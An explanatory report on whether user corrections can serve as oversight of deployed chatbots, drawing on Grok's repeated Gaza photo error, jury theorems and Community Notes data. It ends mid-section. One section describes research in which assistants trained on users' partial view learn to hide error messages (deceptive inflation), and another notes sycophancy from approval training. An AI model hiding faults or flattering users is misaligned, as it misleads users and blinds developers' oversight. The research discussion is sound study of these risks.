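# User Corrections as a Way to Oversee Deployed AI Models

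## What user corrections are and what oversight needs from them

User corrections are signals people give, while using an AI model, that something in its output is wrong. They range from clicking a thumbs-down button to rewriting an answer and attaching a source. Companies collect them mainly to find faults in a model already in use and to train later versions. Corrections are also relevant to scalable oversight, the problem in AI safety research of how to keep supervising AI when its output becomes too plentiful or too hard for experts to check directly. Developers test a model on the cases they thought of, but people then use it in settings nobody tested. Whether these users' scattered corrections amount to reliable supervision depends on who makes them, what they correct, and what the company does with them.

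### One wrong answer and the ways to correct it

In late July 2025, newspapers around the world ran a front-page photograph of a girl pleading for food in a crowd in Gaza, taken by Abdel Kareem Hana for the Associated Press on 26 July. Users of the social network X began asking about it on Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which a user can call into any public thread by tagging its handle (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026, *Asking Grok*). Grok wrongly replied that the picture showed a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq in August 2014, and credited a Reuters photographer, Rodi Said. Few casual readers could have spotted the error. Dirga (2025), in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, checked Said's work for the Australian news agency AAP. Said had photographed Yazidi refugees in 2014, including a girl of similar age and features,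 but Dirga found no picture that matched.

Some users objected in the thread, and others left notes giving the context. At 2.59 am on 28 July, Grok posted a correct answer with the right photographer, date and city. About thirty hours later, it was again telling people that the girl was a Yazidi in Iraq. Grok also said that an Agence France-Presse photograph of a starving child in Gaza was taken in Yemen, then acknowledged the error but repeated it the next day. In Arab News' *Grok, is that Gaza?* (2025), the technology ethicist Louis de Diesbach explained that telling a chatbot it is wrong changes neither its training data nor its alignment, by which he meant the later tuning that settles which answers it treats as good. An objection in the chat becomes part of the text the model uses to write its next reply, but it ordinarily doesn't help someone who asks the same question elsewhere.

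A thumbs-down goes further, to the company. When a user of Anthropic's chatbot Claude presses thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation. In the Playground, a page where developers try out OpenAI's models, organisations can switch on a thumbs-down button that offers to send the conversation so far, including uploaded files. The click itself holds very little information. A thumbs-down on the Gaza answer would not show whether the user disliked the date, the place or the tone. A report form with a text box lets the user give the reason, but it requires some typing.

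When the output is a draft, the user can edit it to correct a mistake. For example, a picture editor who had asked for a caption could replace "Sinjar, 2014" with "Gaza City, 2025", and comparing the two versions would show both the error and its correction. Microsoft recommends using edits as feedback in its guidance for designers of AI products, provided the product makes clear to users that their edits will be used this way.

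People can also complain in public. In August 2024, five American secretaries of state, who run elections in their states, wrote an open letter about a wrong answer Grok gave on ballot deadlines. X then began to show a link to an official voting website, according to Fortune (2024). Such complaints may contradict a company's account of its service. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) describes users posting Grok's bizarre replies while xAI reported that its services were operational.

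On X, users can also correct a post through Community Notes. X describes this as a programme in which volunteer contributors add context to posts that may mislead and rate each other's notes. X shows a note to everyone only when enough contributors with different points of view have rated it helpful, which it determines with a published scoring formula.

These channels differ in how the developer learns of the problem. *Explicit feedback* comes through a channel made for it, such as a rating button or a report form. *Implicit feedback* is inferred from ordinary behaviour, such as objecting in the next message or deleting suggested code. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses a list, taken from earlier work, of four kinds of negative feedback found in chats. The user may rephrase the request, say the answer is wrong without correcting it, say it is wrong and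 correct it, or ask for something it left out. In the Gaza thread, only a user who named the photographer, the place or the date would have been correcting the answer.

A person, or more often another language model, has to sort the messages into these kinds, and the boundary between them is not sharp. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as feedback, since it implies that the first plot fell short, but it might equally be a new request that occurred to the user on seeing the plot. A public complaint is explicit, but if it doesn't reach the developer through a feedback channel, someone there has to look for it, as with implicit feedback.

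### Why a crowd of users looks like an answer

The term *scalable oversight* comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), where it means the problem of getting a system to behave well when thorough judgments are scarce and quick ones are misleading. The paper gives the example of an office-cleaning robot whose designers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor or whether the user seems happy on seeing the room. A robot that sweeps the mess under the rug does well on both. The paper calls this *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the measured reward without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

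A thumbs-up is very close to "does the user seem happy", but Amodei and colleagues also saw value in weak evidence. One of their suggestions is distant supervision, in which people give noisy hints about the right evaluation, or information about the system's decisions in the aggregate, instead of carefully judging each one. They also remark that the robot could ask the people in the office whether they had lost anything before it threw things away. Those people would know whether a stray phone was theirs, which a hired inspector would not.

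Later work put more emphasis on overseers' ability. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs, including models that mislead their overseers or know things they do not. *Confirmation bias* (2025) argues that people most want AI where expert judgment is unreliable or scarce, but need that same judgment to be confident that the AI works. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm reviewers long before the output exceeds experts' understanding. They write about the code and experiments that AI now produces inside laboratories, and they know of no literature on scaling *human* oversight to that volume.

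Users seem to help with both difficulties. Their number grows with the output, since most answers have at least one reader, who had a reason to ask. Together they also know far more than any review team. A pharmacist can notice a wrong dose, and a town's resident can notice that a street does not exist. Some users discover an error only later, when the code fails or a form is returned. The makers of Community Notes reasoned similarly about misleading posts. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, they recall that small teams of reviewers could not match the speed or scale of the internet, and that many people did not want a company deciding what was misleading.

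Pooling partial knowledge has some formal support. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers tasks that exceed any single expert's knowledge, and shows how to estimate a system's performance from *complementary labels*, which rule out an answer without giving the right one. A user who writes only "that's not Iraq" has supplied something like a complementary label. But the statistical guarantees do not apply to user corrections, because users choose which questions to ask and when to correct the system, whereas an evaluator collecting labels can control which questions people see.

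Users have no formal role in oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar on human oversight, lists operators, domain experts, developers and compliance officers as examples of overseers. A user who objects to an answer usually has no training for the role and no power to change the system. Corrections become oversight only when someone who can change the system receives them and acts on them.

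### Finding faults and training the model

In *fault detection*, people inside or outside the company use corrections to find errors and then decide what to change. In the ballot complaint, the officials pointed out a wrong answer, and X chose to add a link to a voting site, a remedy that no rating could have specified. A correction can be useful even if the user is wrong about the cause of the error. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, tracks the posts on which the most people ask Grok whether something is true, on the reasoning that many such requests make a post worth checking, whatever Grok replies. Corrections can direct attention to a model's answers in the same way.

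When corrections serve as a *training signal*, they change the model's weights directly, the weights being the very many numbers that determine its output. The usual method is *preference tuning*: training that makes responses people approved of more likely and responses they disapproved of less likely. Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, in *Bridging the Gap*, a 2023 survey of human feedback in text generation, set out the common form of it. People first compare responses to the same prompt. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give each response a score *s*, adjusting it until the preferred responses tend to come out ahead. The predicted chance that people prefer response A to response B is

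σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

so that equal scores mean even odds and a lead of two points means about 88 per cent. In the last step the chatbot writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the chatbot's weights so as to raise, on average,

s − β · log(P_new / P_old).

P_new and P_old are the probabilities that the tuned and the original model give to the response, and β sets the penalty for drifting from the original. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a chatbot tuned too hard against it gets high scores but gives worse answers. Thumbs up and down each rate one response instead of comparing two, but a developer can still train the reward model on them directly, or skip the reward model and train the chatbot to imitate only the responses that people liked.

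By the end of this process, nobody looks at individual corrections. Suppose a thousand users had marked down the Gaza answer. Their ratings would fit the lesson "check the date of a photograph" and the lesson "do not contradict people about a war" equally well. The model can learn either one in training and apply it to prompts that have nothing to do with photographs. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Training on approval can strengthen it, since people often enjoy agreement. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 and gave excessive flattery as the reason.

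Users seldom choose whether their corrections go into an engineer's list of faults or a training set, and the same click can end up in both. OpenAI trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, and it also accepts thumbs up and down from those who have opted out.

A third option, which Fernandes and colleagues call feedback memory, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The system stores each correction as text, or as a string of numbers that encodes its meaning. When a similar question comes in, it searches the stored corrections and adds what it finds to the prompt. An entry giving the true origin of Hana's photograph might have kept the error from returning on 29 July. The system would retrieve a false entry just as reliably, but an engineer can delete that entry much more easily than remove a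 false correction from the weights.

### Six tests

How far corrections can be relied on, in either use, depends on six properties. A hypothetical example illustrates two of them. A model gives 10,000 answers, 500 of which are wrong. Users object to 100 answers and are right about 60 of them.

*Coverage* is the share of real errors that receive a visible or usable correction, here 60 out of 500, or 12 per cent. It is the hardest of the six to measure because the company sees the 100 objections but not the 500 errors. A user may say nothing because the answer was good, because they missed the mistake, or because objecting was too much trouble. According to Microsoft's guidance, people who notice a mistake may not correct it because they do not know that they can, cannot see how, or find repeated corrections more work than doing the task themselves.

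*Accuracy* is the share of corrections that are right, 60 per cent in the example. Columbia Journalism Review reports that in October 2025 the American broadcaster MSNBC showed current footage of a large protest crowd in Boston, and somebody drafted a Community Note wrongly saying that it dated from 2017. A team using corrections to find faults loses time checking the wrong ones. In training, a wrong correction pushes the model towards the error unless somebody filters it out.

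*Latency* is the time from an error to a usable correction. The secretaries of state said that Grok kept repeating the false ballot information for ten days. The correct reply about the Gaza photograph came quickly, but it was not a usable correction because it did not last.

Corrections also need *representativeness*, meaning that the people who object, and the errors they object to, resemble users and errors as a whole. Fernandes and colleagues point out that developers who gather data from user interactions may have no control over the expertise of the people supplying it. Low coverage is tolerable for fault detection if the few corrections come from all kinds of users and cover all kinds of errors. If they all come from one language or one profession, the developer will fix the problems that group reports and may assume that the model works well for everyone else.

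*Resistance to manipulation* concerns people who submit corrections in bad faith, or in such numbers that they outweigh everyone else. Users who wanted the Gaza photograph to be old had a motive to give the true answer a low rating. A company that trains on ratings gives these users a way to influence what the model tells others.

The last test is *independence* from the model's own influence on its users. A correction is most useful when it rests on something the model did not supply, and a user whom the model has persuaded will not object at all. *LLM Wardens* (2026) studies a second model that watches a conversation and privately warns the user about manipulation. The influence can also be circular. According to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*, Grok cited the MSNBC note to people who asked about the footage while the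 note was still an unapproved draft. Senator Ted Cruz then accused the broadcaster in a post he later deleted. Columbia Journalism Review traces his post to screenshots of the note, and That's Nonsense traces it to Grok. AI programs now write Community Notes as well. While building one, DiResta (2026) discovered that X itself runs the six that dominate, as she reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*. When a note and a chatbot's answer agree, both may be repeating the same mistake.

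## Theory: when many scattered judgments can be trusted

### Knowledge that only users have

The idea that users together know things a review team does not has a well-known precedent in economics. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central planning on the ground that the knowledge a planner needs never exists in one place. Much of it concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine stands idle or which steamer is about to sail half empty. Shippers and estate agents make a living from such facts, which go out of date before any central office could collect them. Users' knowledge of their own work and surroundings is of the same kind, and to that extent Hayek's argument supports collecting their corrections.

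But Hayek was asking who should decide how to use resources, which is a different problem from establishing a fact. He conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, though he added that this only shifts the difficulty to choosing them. It doesn't follow from his argument that a thousand patients would judge a drug interaction better than a pharmacologist. His objection to statistics also applies to a count of thumbs-down clicks. He held that statistics cannot convey knowledge of circumstances to a central authority, because statisticians lump together things that differ in the details that matter.

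Hayek's own remedy was to leave decisions to the "man on the spot" and have everyone else learn the little they need to know from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without learning why. Buyers and sellers also lose money when they misjudge, whereas a user who clicks thumbs-down loses nothing by being wrong. The closest match to Hayek's remedy is a user who edits a draft and then uses the edited version. The theory of pooling judgments, which predates Hayek, addresses whether a developer can learn the truth from ten thousand such edits or clicks.

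### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how likely a majority is to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the modern version, in which a group votes between two alternatives, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, independently of the others. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group than in a smaller one (both of odd size, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

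Suppose raters have to decide whether a photograph comes from Gaza or Iraq, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. A majority of 11 raters will be right about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. On average, about 61 of the 101 raters will be right. The actual number seldom differs from that by more than ten, so it rarely falls below the 51 needed for a majority.

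If each rater is right only 45 per cent of the time, the same arithmetic means that adding raters makes the majority less reliable. A majority vote of 101 raters is then right about 16 per cent of the time, and a vote of 1,001 less than once in a thousand. Whether the majority can be trusted therefore depends on whether users are right more than half the time on the question at hand. They may be well above half when judging whether a piece of code runs, but well below it when judging a plausible falsehood like Grok's story about the Yazidi girl.

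Adding less accurate voters can also make a majority less accurate. If an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time votes with two people who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 79 per cent of the time. A company that makes its feedback button easier to find may therefore get more votes but a less accurate majority.

The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer. Where a photo was taken is clearly a matter of fact, but whether a reply was too blunt may not be, and ratings of bluntness mostly record what people like. Finally, everyone votes in Condorcet's model, whereas a developer hears only from the users who choose to respond.

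### When raters make the same mistakes

Independence is the hardest of Condorcet's conditions to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that votes may not be statistically independent even when the voters do not influence one another. The voters may still rely on the same evidence, the same concepts or the same misleading witness. Everyone who judged the Gaza photograph on a screen saw the same picture, and many saw the same confident reply from Grok, so if one of them got it wrong, the others probably did too.

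Statisticians measure this with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if one rater's being right has no bearing on another's and 1 if all raters are always right or wrong together. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short derivation of its effect. Let *p* be each rater's chance of being right. The share of correct votes among *n* raters then has the variance

p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)r].

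The first part is the variance for independent raters, and the bracket adds what each pair of raters has in common. A group of *n* correlated raters therefore gives as steady a result as a smaller number of independent ones. That smaller number is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 101 raters and a correlation of r = 0.2, the effective sample size is 101/21, or about five. A million raters with the same correlation also count as about five, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/r.

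*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses this number to estimate the majority's accuracy, assuming the vote share follows a bell curve. For 101 raters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the estimate falls from 98 per cent to about 67 per cent, which is not much better than asking one rater.

That estimate can be far off, however. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that the effective sample size determines how much the vote share varies, while the majority's accuracy also depends on how the raters come to share their errors. Suppose all 101 raters copy the same screenshot one time in five and otherwise judge independently. The correlation between their judgments is 0.2, but the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time, because the raters still judge independently in four cases out of five.

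Suppose instead that a quarter of all questions are misleading, and that raters are right 22 per cent of the time on those and 73 per cent of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is still about 60 per cent and the correlation about 0.2. The majority is right 75 per cent of the time, because it gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong.

Misleading questions matter most for oversight, and more raters will not help with them. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a jury theorem with more realistic conditions, under which large crowds do better than small groups but remain fallible. The encyclopedia's version assumes that people face helpful circumstances at least as often as equally misleading ones. Leaving aside questions on which the evidence points neither way, a crowd's accuracy then levels off, as the crowd grows, at the share of questions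 on which the evidence points towards the truth. A developer who relies on majority verdicts will therefore miss the faults that fool most users.

Adding *LLM judges*, language models that grade the outputs of other models, can yield far fewer independent votes than the number of judges added. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models released in 2024 and 2025 by seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 94 per cent expected from independent judges of the same ability. When all nine agreed, they were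 still wrong 9 per cent of the time.

More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes barely helped. Across four datasets, the stable methods closed at most 11 per cent of the gap, even when Kohli gave them access to the correct answers. Simulated panels of ten human annotators were worth between four and six independent votes. People therefore seem to err in more varied ways than models do, although Kohli measured the annotators against a majority that their own votes had helped to form. A company that has several models check its users' corrections may be getting fewer independent opinions than the number of models it uses.

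### Looking for agreement between opponents

On a social network, political allegiance is an obvious source of shared error. *Bridging-based ranking* addresses this by selecting items rated well by people who usually disagree, rather than items with the most votes. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that Twitter (now X) developed for the pilot of Community Notes. An earlier version of the pilot recommended a note when at least 84 per cent of its ratings were favourable, so any group that could organise enough votes could manipulate it.

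The input is a large table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. A cell holds 1 if the rater found the note helpful, 0 if not, and, in the later version, 0.5 for "somewhat helpful". Most cells are empty, since nobody rates more than a small fraction of the notes. The program then tries to reproduce the filled cells with this formula:

predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor).

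The global mean reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and the rater intercept reflects how lenient this rater is. The two factors place the rater and the note on a single line of opinion. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of the midpoint and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for leniency and viewpoint, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note.

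The program receives no labels for who is on the left or the right. It starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them all together to reduce the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings. It also penalises large values, a standard technique called regularisation, with a penalty five times as heavy on the intercepts as on the factors. The program therefore attributes as much of the approval as it can to shared viewpoint, and gives a note a high intercept only if raters with different factors liked it.

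In the 2022 version, a note with an intercept of at least 0.40 had enough cross-viewpoint support to receive *Helpful status* and be shown to everyone. A note at −0.08 or below counted as unhelpful, and anything in between needed more ratings. After a first pass through the data, the program dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional verdicts less than 66 per cent of the time, along with people who had written too many poor notes, and then calculated everything again. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a note must now also have a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, so a strongly partisan note fails even with a high intercept.

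A simplified example shows how the formula works when one side far outnumbers the other. Suppose that 90 of 100 raters are on side A, with a factor of +1, and 10 are on side B, with a factor of −1. The example leaves out the global mean, differences in leniency and the penalties. Everyone on side A likes the first note, and nobody on side B does. The second note is liked by 90 per cent of each side.

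| | Approval on side A | Approval on side B | Average rating | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 100% | 0% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second note | 90% | 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

For the first note, the intercept plus the factor must equal 1 (side A's rating) and the intercept minus the factor must equal 0 (side B's), so both are 0.5. For the second note, both sums must equal 0.9, so the intercept is 0.9 and the factor is 0. The two notes therefore get different intercepts, although a simple vote could not tell them apart.

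In this simplified case the intercept is just the average of the two sides' approval rates, whatever their sizes. If side A brought in another 900 supporters for the first note, its average rating would rise to 0.99 but its intercept would stay at 0.5. This deals directly with one kind of correlated error, because the formula in effect gives each side one vote, on the assumption that people on the same side tend to make the same mistakes. (The threshold of 0.40 does not apply to these figures, since the actual formula first takes out the global mean and the raters' leniency.)

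The simplified case ignores the penalties, which matter a good deal when ratings are scarce. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the current penalty has the same effect as starting every note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. A note whose intercept would eventually settle at 0.5 then needs about 36 real ratings to reach 0.40. The penalty protects against flukes and organised support that takes little effort, but it also delays good notes. About a third of the notes that failed only on the intercept would have passed with more ratings of the same quality.

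Placing raters on a single line of opinion is another simplification. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic formula to 213 million ratings and found that raters also divide along a second line, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Two people with the same politics may disagree about whether to believe a health agency. If both endorse a note about a vaccine, they have bridged a real disagreement, but a formula with only one line places them close together. Developers who wanted to apply bridging to corrections of AI answers would have to find out which divisions matter among their users. On medical questions, the important division might be between doctors and patients.

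### Why agreement is not truth

A high intercept shows that people with different views found a note helpful. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) describes it as a measure of *perceived* helpfulness, and both sides can be wrong about the same note. In the simplified case, a false note that fits an assumption both sides share would score 0.9, while a true note that one side rejects would score 0.5. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) concludes from a study of 1.9 million notes that a system requiring support from both sides will leave many of the most divisive posts uncorrected, including posts about elections.

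Wojcik and colleagues recognised that people may approve of misleading notes that suit their existing beliefs, so they did not rely on ratings alone to test their method. In surveys, they showed some Twitter users a post alone and others the same post with a note. In the final wave of surveys, those who saw a note chosen by the formula were about 26 per cent less likely to agree with the post's claim. This is useful evidence if the notes were right, but a persuasive false note would have produced the same result, so someone would still need to check the notes against the facts.

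Bridging also needs data that most AI products do not generate. The 2022 version ignored notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who had rated fewer than ten notes. A Grok reply in a public thread may well attract five ratings, but an answer in a private chat usually has one reader. To use bridging there, a developer would have to group answers that make the same claim and then treat users' reactions to any of them as ratings of that claim. Grouping mistakes would mix reactions to different claims.

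X already applies the method to text written by AI. Since February 2026, Grok has drafted some Community Notes, and contributors rate the drafts and suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same kind of formula decides whether a draft appears. These contributors have volunteered to check the drafts and can see the disputed post, whereas ordinary chatbot users often see much less of what they are judging.

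### Faults that users cannot see

Users can only correct behavior they can see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a developer trains a model on feedback from people who see only part of what it did. One example is ChatGPT users who rate an answer thumbs up or down without having seen the web pages the model consulted. In the main example, an AI assistant installs software on a user's computer. The user sees only a log of the results, and the assistant can add an instruction to its commands that discards error messages.

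For example, suppose an installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6 points to the user, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6, because the user does not know there is something to repair. An assistant that leaves error messages on averages 0.5 points, and one that discards them averages 0.

When the installation succeeds, the user sees that with either assistant. But a log that doesn't mention the program might mean that the assistant never tried to install it, which is worth 0, or that it failed and hid the failure. A trusting user who thinks a hidden failure is only 10 per cent likely will value such a log at −0.6. On this user's ratings, the open assistant still gets 0.5 points on average, but the one that hides errors gets 2.7. Training on the ratings therefore favours hiding errors unless the user is more than 83 per cent sure that such a log means a hidden failure.

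Lang and colleagues prove a general result about such cases. How good a model's work looks equals how good it is, plus the amount by which people overrate it, minus the amount by which they underrate it. So if training on people's judgments produces a model whose work looks better than the best possible model's but is worse, people must either overrate its work more or underrate it less than they do the best model's. Lang and colleagues call the first *deceptive inflation*, as when the assistant discards error messages.

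The second is *overjustification*, in which a model spends too much effort showing that it has done well. An assistant might fill the log with details of every successful step because a suspicious user would otherwise assume it had done nothing. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting recounting last week's work, which keeps the supervisor informed but leaves no time to plan the next step.

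The theorem holds even with unlimited feedback, so collecting more ratings does not solve the problem. It assumes that what happened fully determines what people see. In principle, a developer who knew exactly what users inferred from each log could correct for their limited view. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated users in four small test cases. Ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while the corrected version found it in three cases, though they think one of those was luck.

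Sometimes no such correction is possible. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant has switched off the error messages, so no number of ratings can reveal that users would object to switching them off. These very small artificial environments show that the training pushes models toward hiding their faults, but they cannot show how often commercial models learn to do so.

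Users can't report faults that are hidden from them, so their corrections won't reveal those faults to the developer. If the developer also trains on the corrections, the model may learn to turn visible faults into hidden ones. Complaints would then fall, and anyone tracking their number would think the model had improved.

Lang and colleagues mention two possible remedies: combining cheap user ratings with expensive evaluations by people who see everything the model did, or finding ways for users to question the model about its actions. Late feedback might also help. A user who reports a week later that a program does not run provides information that was missing from the log, although the developer still has to match the report to the original conversation.

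### How reports become evidence

If users see a fault but very few report it, a single complaint may still reveal an obvious error, such as a wrong election date. Other faults show up only in a pattern across many reports, such as when a model gives poor answers mainly to one group of people. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) notes that those who monitor vaccines look at what reports of bad reactions have in common, rather than treating any individual report as the event of concern.

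A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the way a developer sorts complaints. A model has 10 million conversations in a month, and a new fault affects 100,000 of them. If 20 per cent of the affected users notice the fault and 1 per cent of those report it, the company receives 200 reports about it, along with about 20,000 routine complaints about other things.

If routine complaints arrive independently, their monthly number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √20,000, or 141. The extra 200 reports are about 1.4 standard deviations, a rise that chance alone would match or exceed roughly one month in twelve, so nobody watching the total would have good reason to investigate.

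Now suppose the fault affects only conversations in one language, which make up 2 per cent of the traffic. If complaints are spread evenly, that language normally accounts for 400 of them, with a standard deviation of 20. The same 200 extra reports now put its total 10 standard deviations above normal, so the fault is unmistakable even though only one affected conversation in 500 led to a report. A company can therefore detect faults well with low coverage if the fault is concentrated in one part of the traffic and the company sorts its complaints in a way that separates out that part.

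Waiting longer works less well than sorting the reports. After ten months the unsorted reports would be about 4.5 standard deviations above the routine level, but by then the fault would have affected a million conversations. The calculation is also valid only if the company knows its routine level very precisely, since the fault adds only 1 per cent to the total. A news story about the company could easily change the total by more than that, because the complaints it prompts, like votes based on the same screenshot, are not independent.

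Sorting also cannot help with a fault that hardly any users notice. If 0.2 per cent of the affected users noticed it, instead of 20 per cent, the company would receive two reports, which is only a tenth of a standard deviation even within the right language.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) sets out a formal method for finding groups that a system harms more than others. The administrators of a database of reports must know what share of all users each group makes up. As each report arrives, they test whether the group's share of reports exceeds its share of users by a chosen factor.

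Testing many groups repeatedly increases the risk of a false alarm, so the method requires stronger evidence as the number of groups grows. However, the number of reports needed rises slowly, with the logarithm of the number of groups. In the invented case, a company that checked 1,000 parts of its traffic once, and wanted at most a 5 per cent chance of any false alarm, would need a rise of about 3.9 standard deviations in one of them, so a rise of ten is more than enough.

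Dai and colleagues tried the method on reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after Covid-19 vaccination, taken from the American vaccine monitoring system. They divided people by age and sex into 29 groups and went through the reports in the order they arrived, testing for any group that filed more than twice its expected share. Depending on the version of the test, men aged 18 to 29 were singled out after 34 to 69 reports, which would have raised an alarm between late February and late March 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men were most at risk.

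The example is encouraging, but it was easier than most cases a developer would face. The researchers already knew which illness to search for, and doctors write many of the reports. Chatbot users complain about thousands of different things, usually without identifying the cause.

The most important assumption in Dai and colleagues' method is a limit on how much groups differ in their readiness to report harm. Without it, no one could tell from the reports alone whether a group files more because it suffers more harm or because it complains more readily. If a group files at least 1.75 times its expected share of reports, and its ratio of reports to actual harm is at most 1.25 times the average, then its risk of harm is at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, times the average.

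The same assumption limits what the invented case can prove. The affected language has 2 per cent of the traffic and, with the extra reports, about 3 per cent of the complaints, or roughly 1.5 times its expected share. A result of 10 standard deviations rules out chance as the explanation, but speakers of this language may simply complain 50 per cent more often than other users. The test that Dai and colleagues ran on the vaccine data would not have flagged the language, because its threshold was twice the expected share. The company could learn more by comparing the language's complaints with those from earlier months, since a habit of complaining should have been there before the fault.

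It would also have to think of sorting by language. Companies can easily sort complaints by language, country or model version, since they usually record these. But a fault that affects only questions about old photographs of refugees will not stand out in any of those categories, so someone has to read what the users wrote to find it.

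## Public records: crowd correction on X and Wikipedia

AI companies rarely publish their users' complaints, so outsiders cannot count how many real faults the complaints catch. X and Wikipedia do publish their correction records. X releases every Community Note with its ratings, including notes that never appeared publicly on posts, and Wikipedia keeps past versions of its articles. Most of these records concern human writing rather than AI output, but they come from large crowds dealing with real errors, often against people who wanted the errors to stand.

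### How long a note takes to appear

Two widely quoted figures for the speed of Community Notes differ by a factor of more than twenty. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), a study from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which tracks extremism and disinformation, found a median delay of 15.6 hours. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA) reported an average of 14 days for early 2025, down from more than 100 days in 2022.

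ISD and DDIA measured different intervals. ISD measured the time from when a misleading post went up to when a note became visible, using English-language posts from March 2024 to March 2025. DDIA measured from when a contributor submitted the note to when X published it "in a definite way", which seems to mean permanently. A note can appear, disappear as new ratings come in and then reappear, but X's rules normally freeze its status two weeks after it is written. That rule may explain much of DDIA's 14-day figure. A few very late notes can also raise an average substantially. If nine notes appear after five hours and a tenth after 140 days, the median is five hours and the average is about 14 days.

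ISD's measure better shows how long readers see a false post without its correction, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti got almost the same result. For notes that reached Helpful status in the first months of 2025, the median time to reach it was 15 hours and 17 minutes from the post, and 4 hours and 47 minutes from the note's submission. Most of the wait seems to come before anyone has written the note, although subtracting one median from the other doesn't give the exact time.

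Speed also varies with the event. In early November 2023, a month into the Israel-Hamas war, ProPublica found that notes on false posts about it took a median of just over five hours to appear. Some appeared almost at once because X had already dealt with the same picture or video. During Hurricanes Helene and Milton a year later, ISD found a median of 46 hours, based on only five notes.

These delays matter because attention on X fades quickly. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues tracked 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023 with a proposed note, recording their reposts, likes, replies and views every five minutes. X eventually showed a note on 6,757 of them. Comparing these posts directly with the rest would mislead, since the two groups may have been spreading at different rates even without the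 notes.

For each post with a note, the researchers therefore built a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that the synthetic control gained reposts, likes, replies and views at the same pace as the real post in the hours before its note appeared. If the synthetic control then gains 500 more reposts and the real post only 270, they attribute the difference of 230 to the note. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier and found no effect in that hour, as they should have.

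After a note appeared, a post got 46 per cent fewer reposts and 13.5 per cent fewer views than its control. Measured from the time of posting, the reductions were only 11.6 per cent for reposts and 5.5 per cent for views. Dividing 11.6 by 46 gives about a quarter, which implies that about three quarters of the reposting happened before the note appeared. The last column of the table below uses the same calculation for faster and slower notes.

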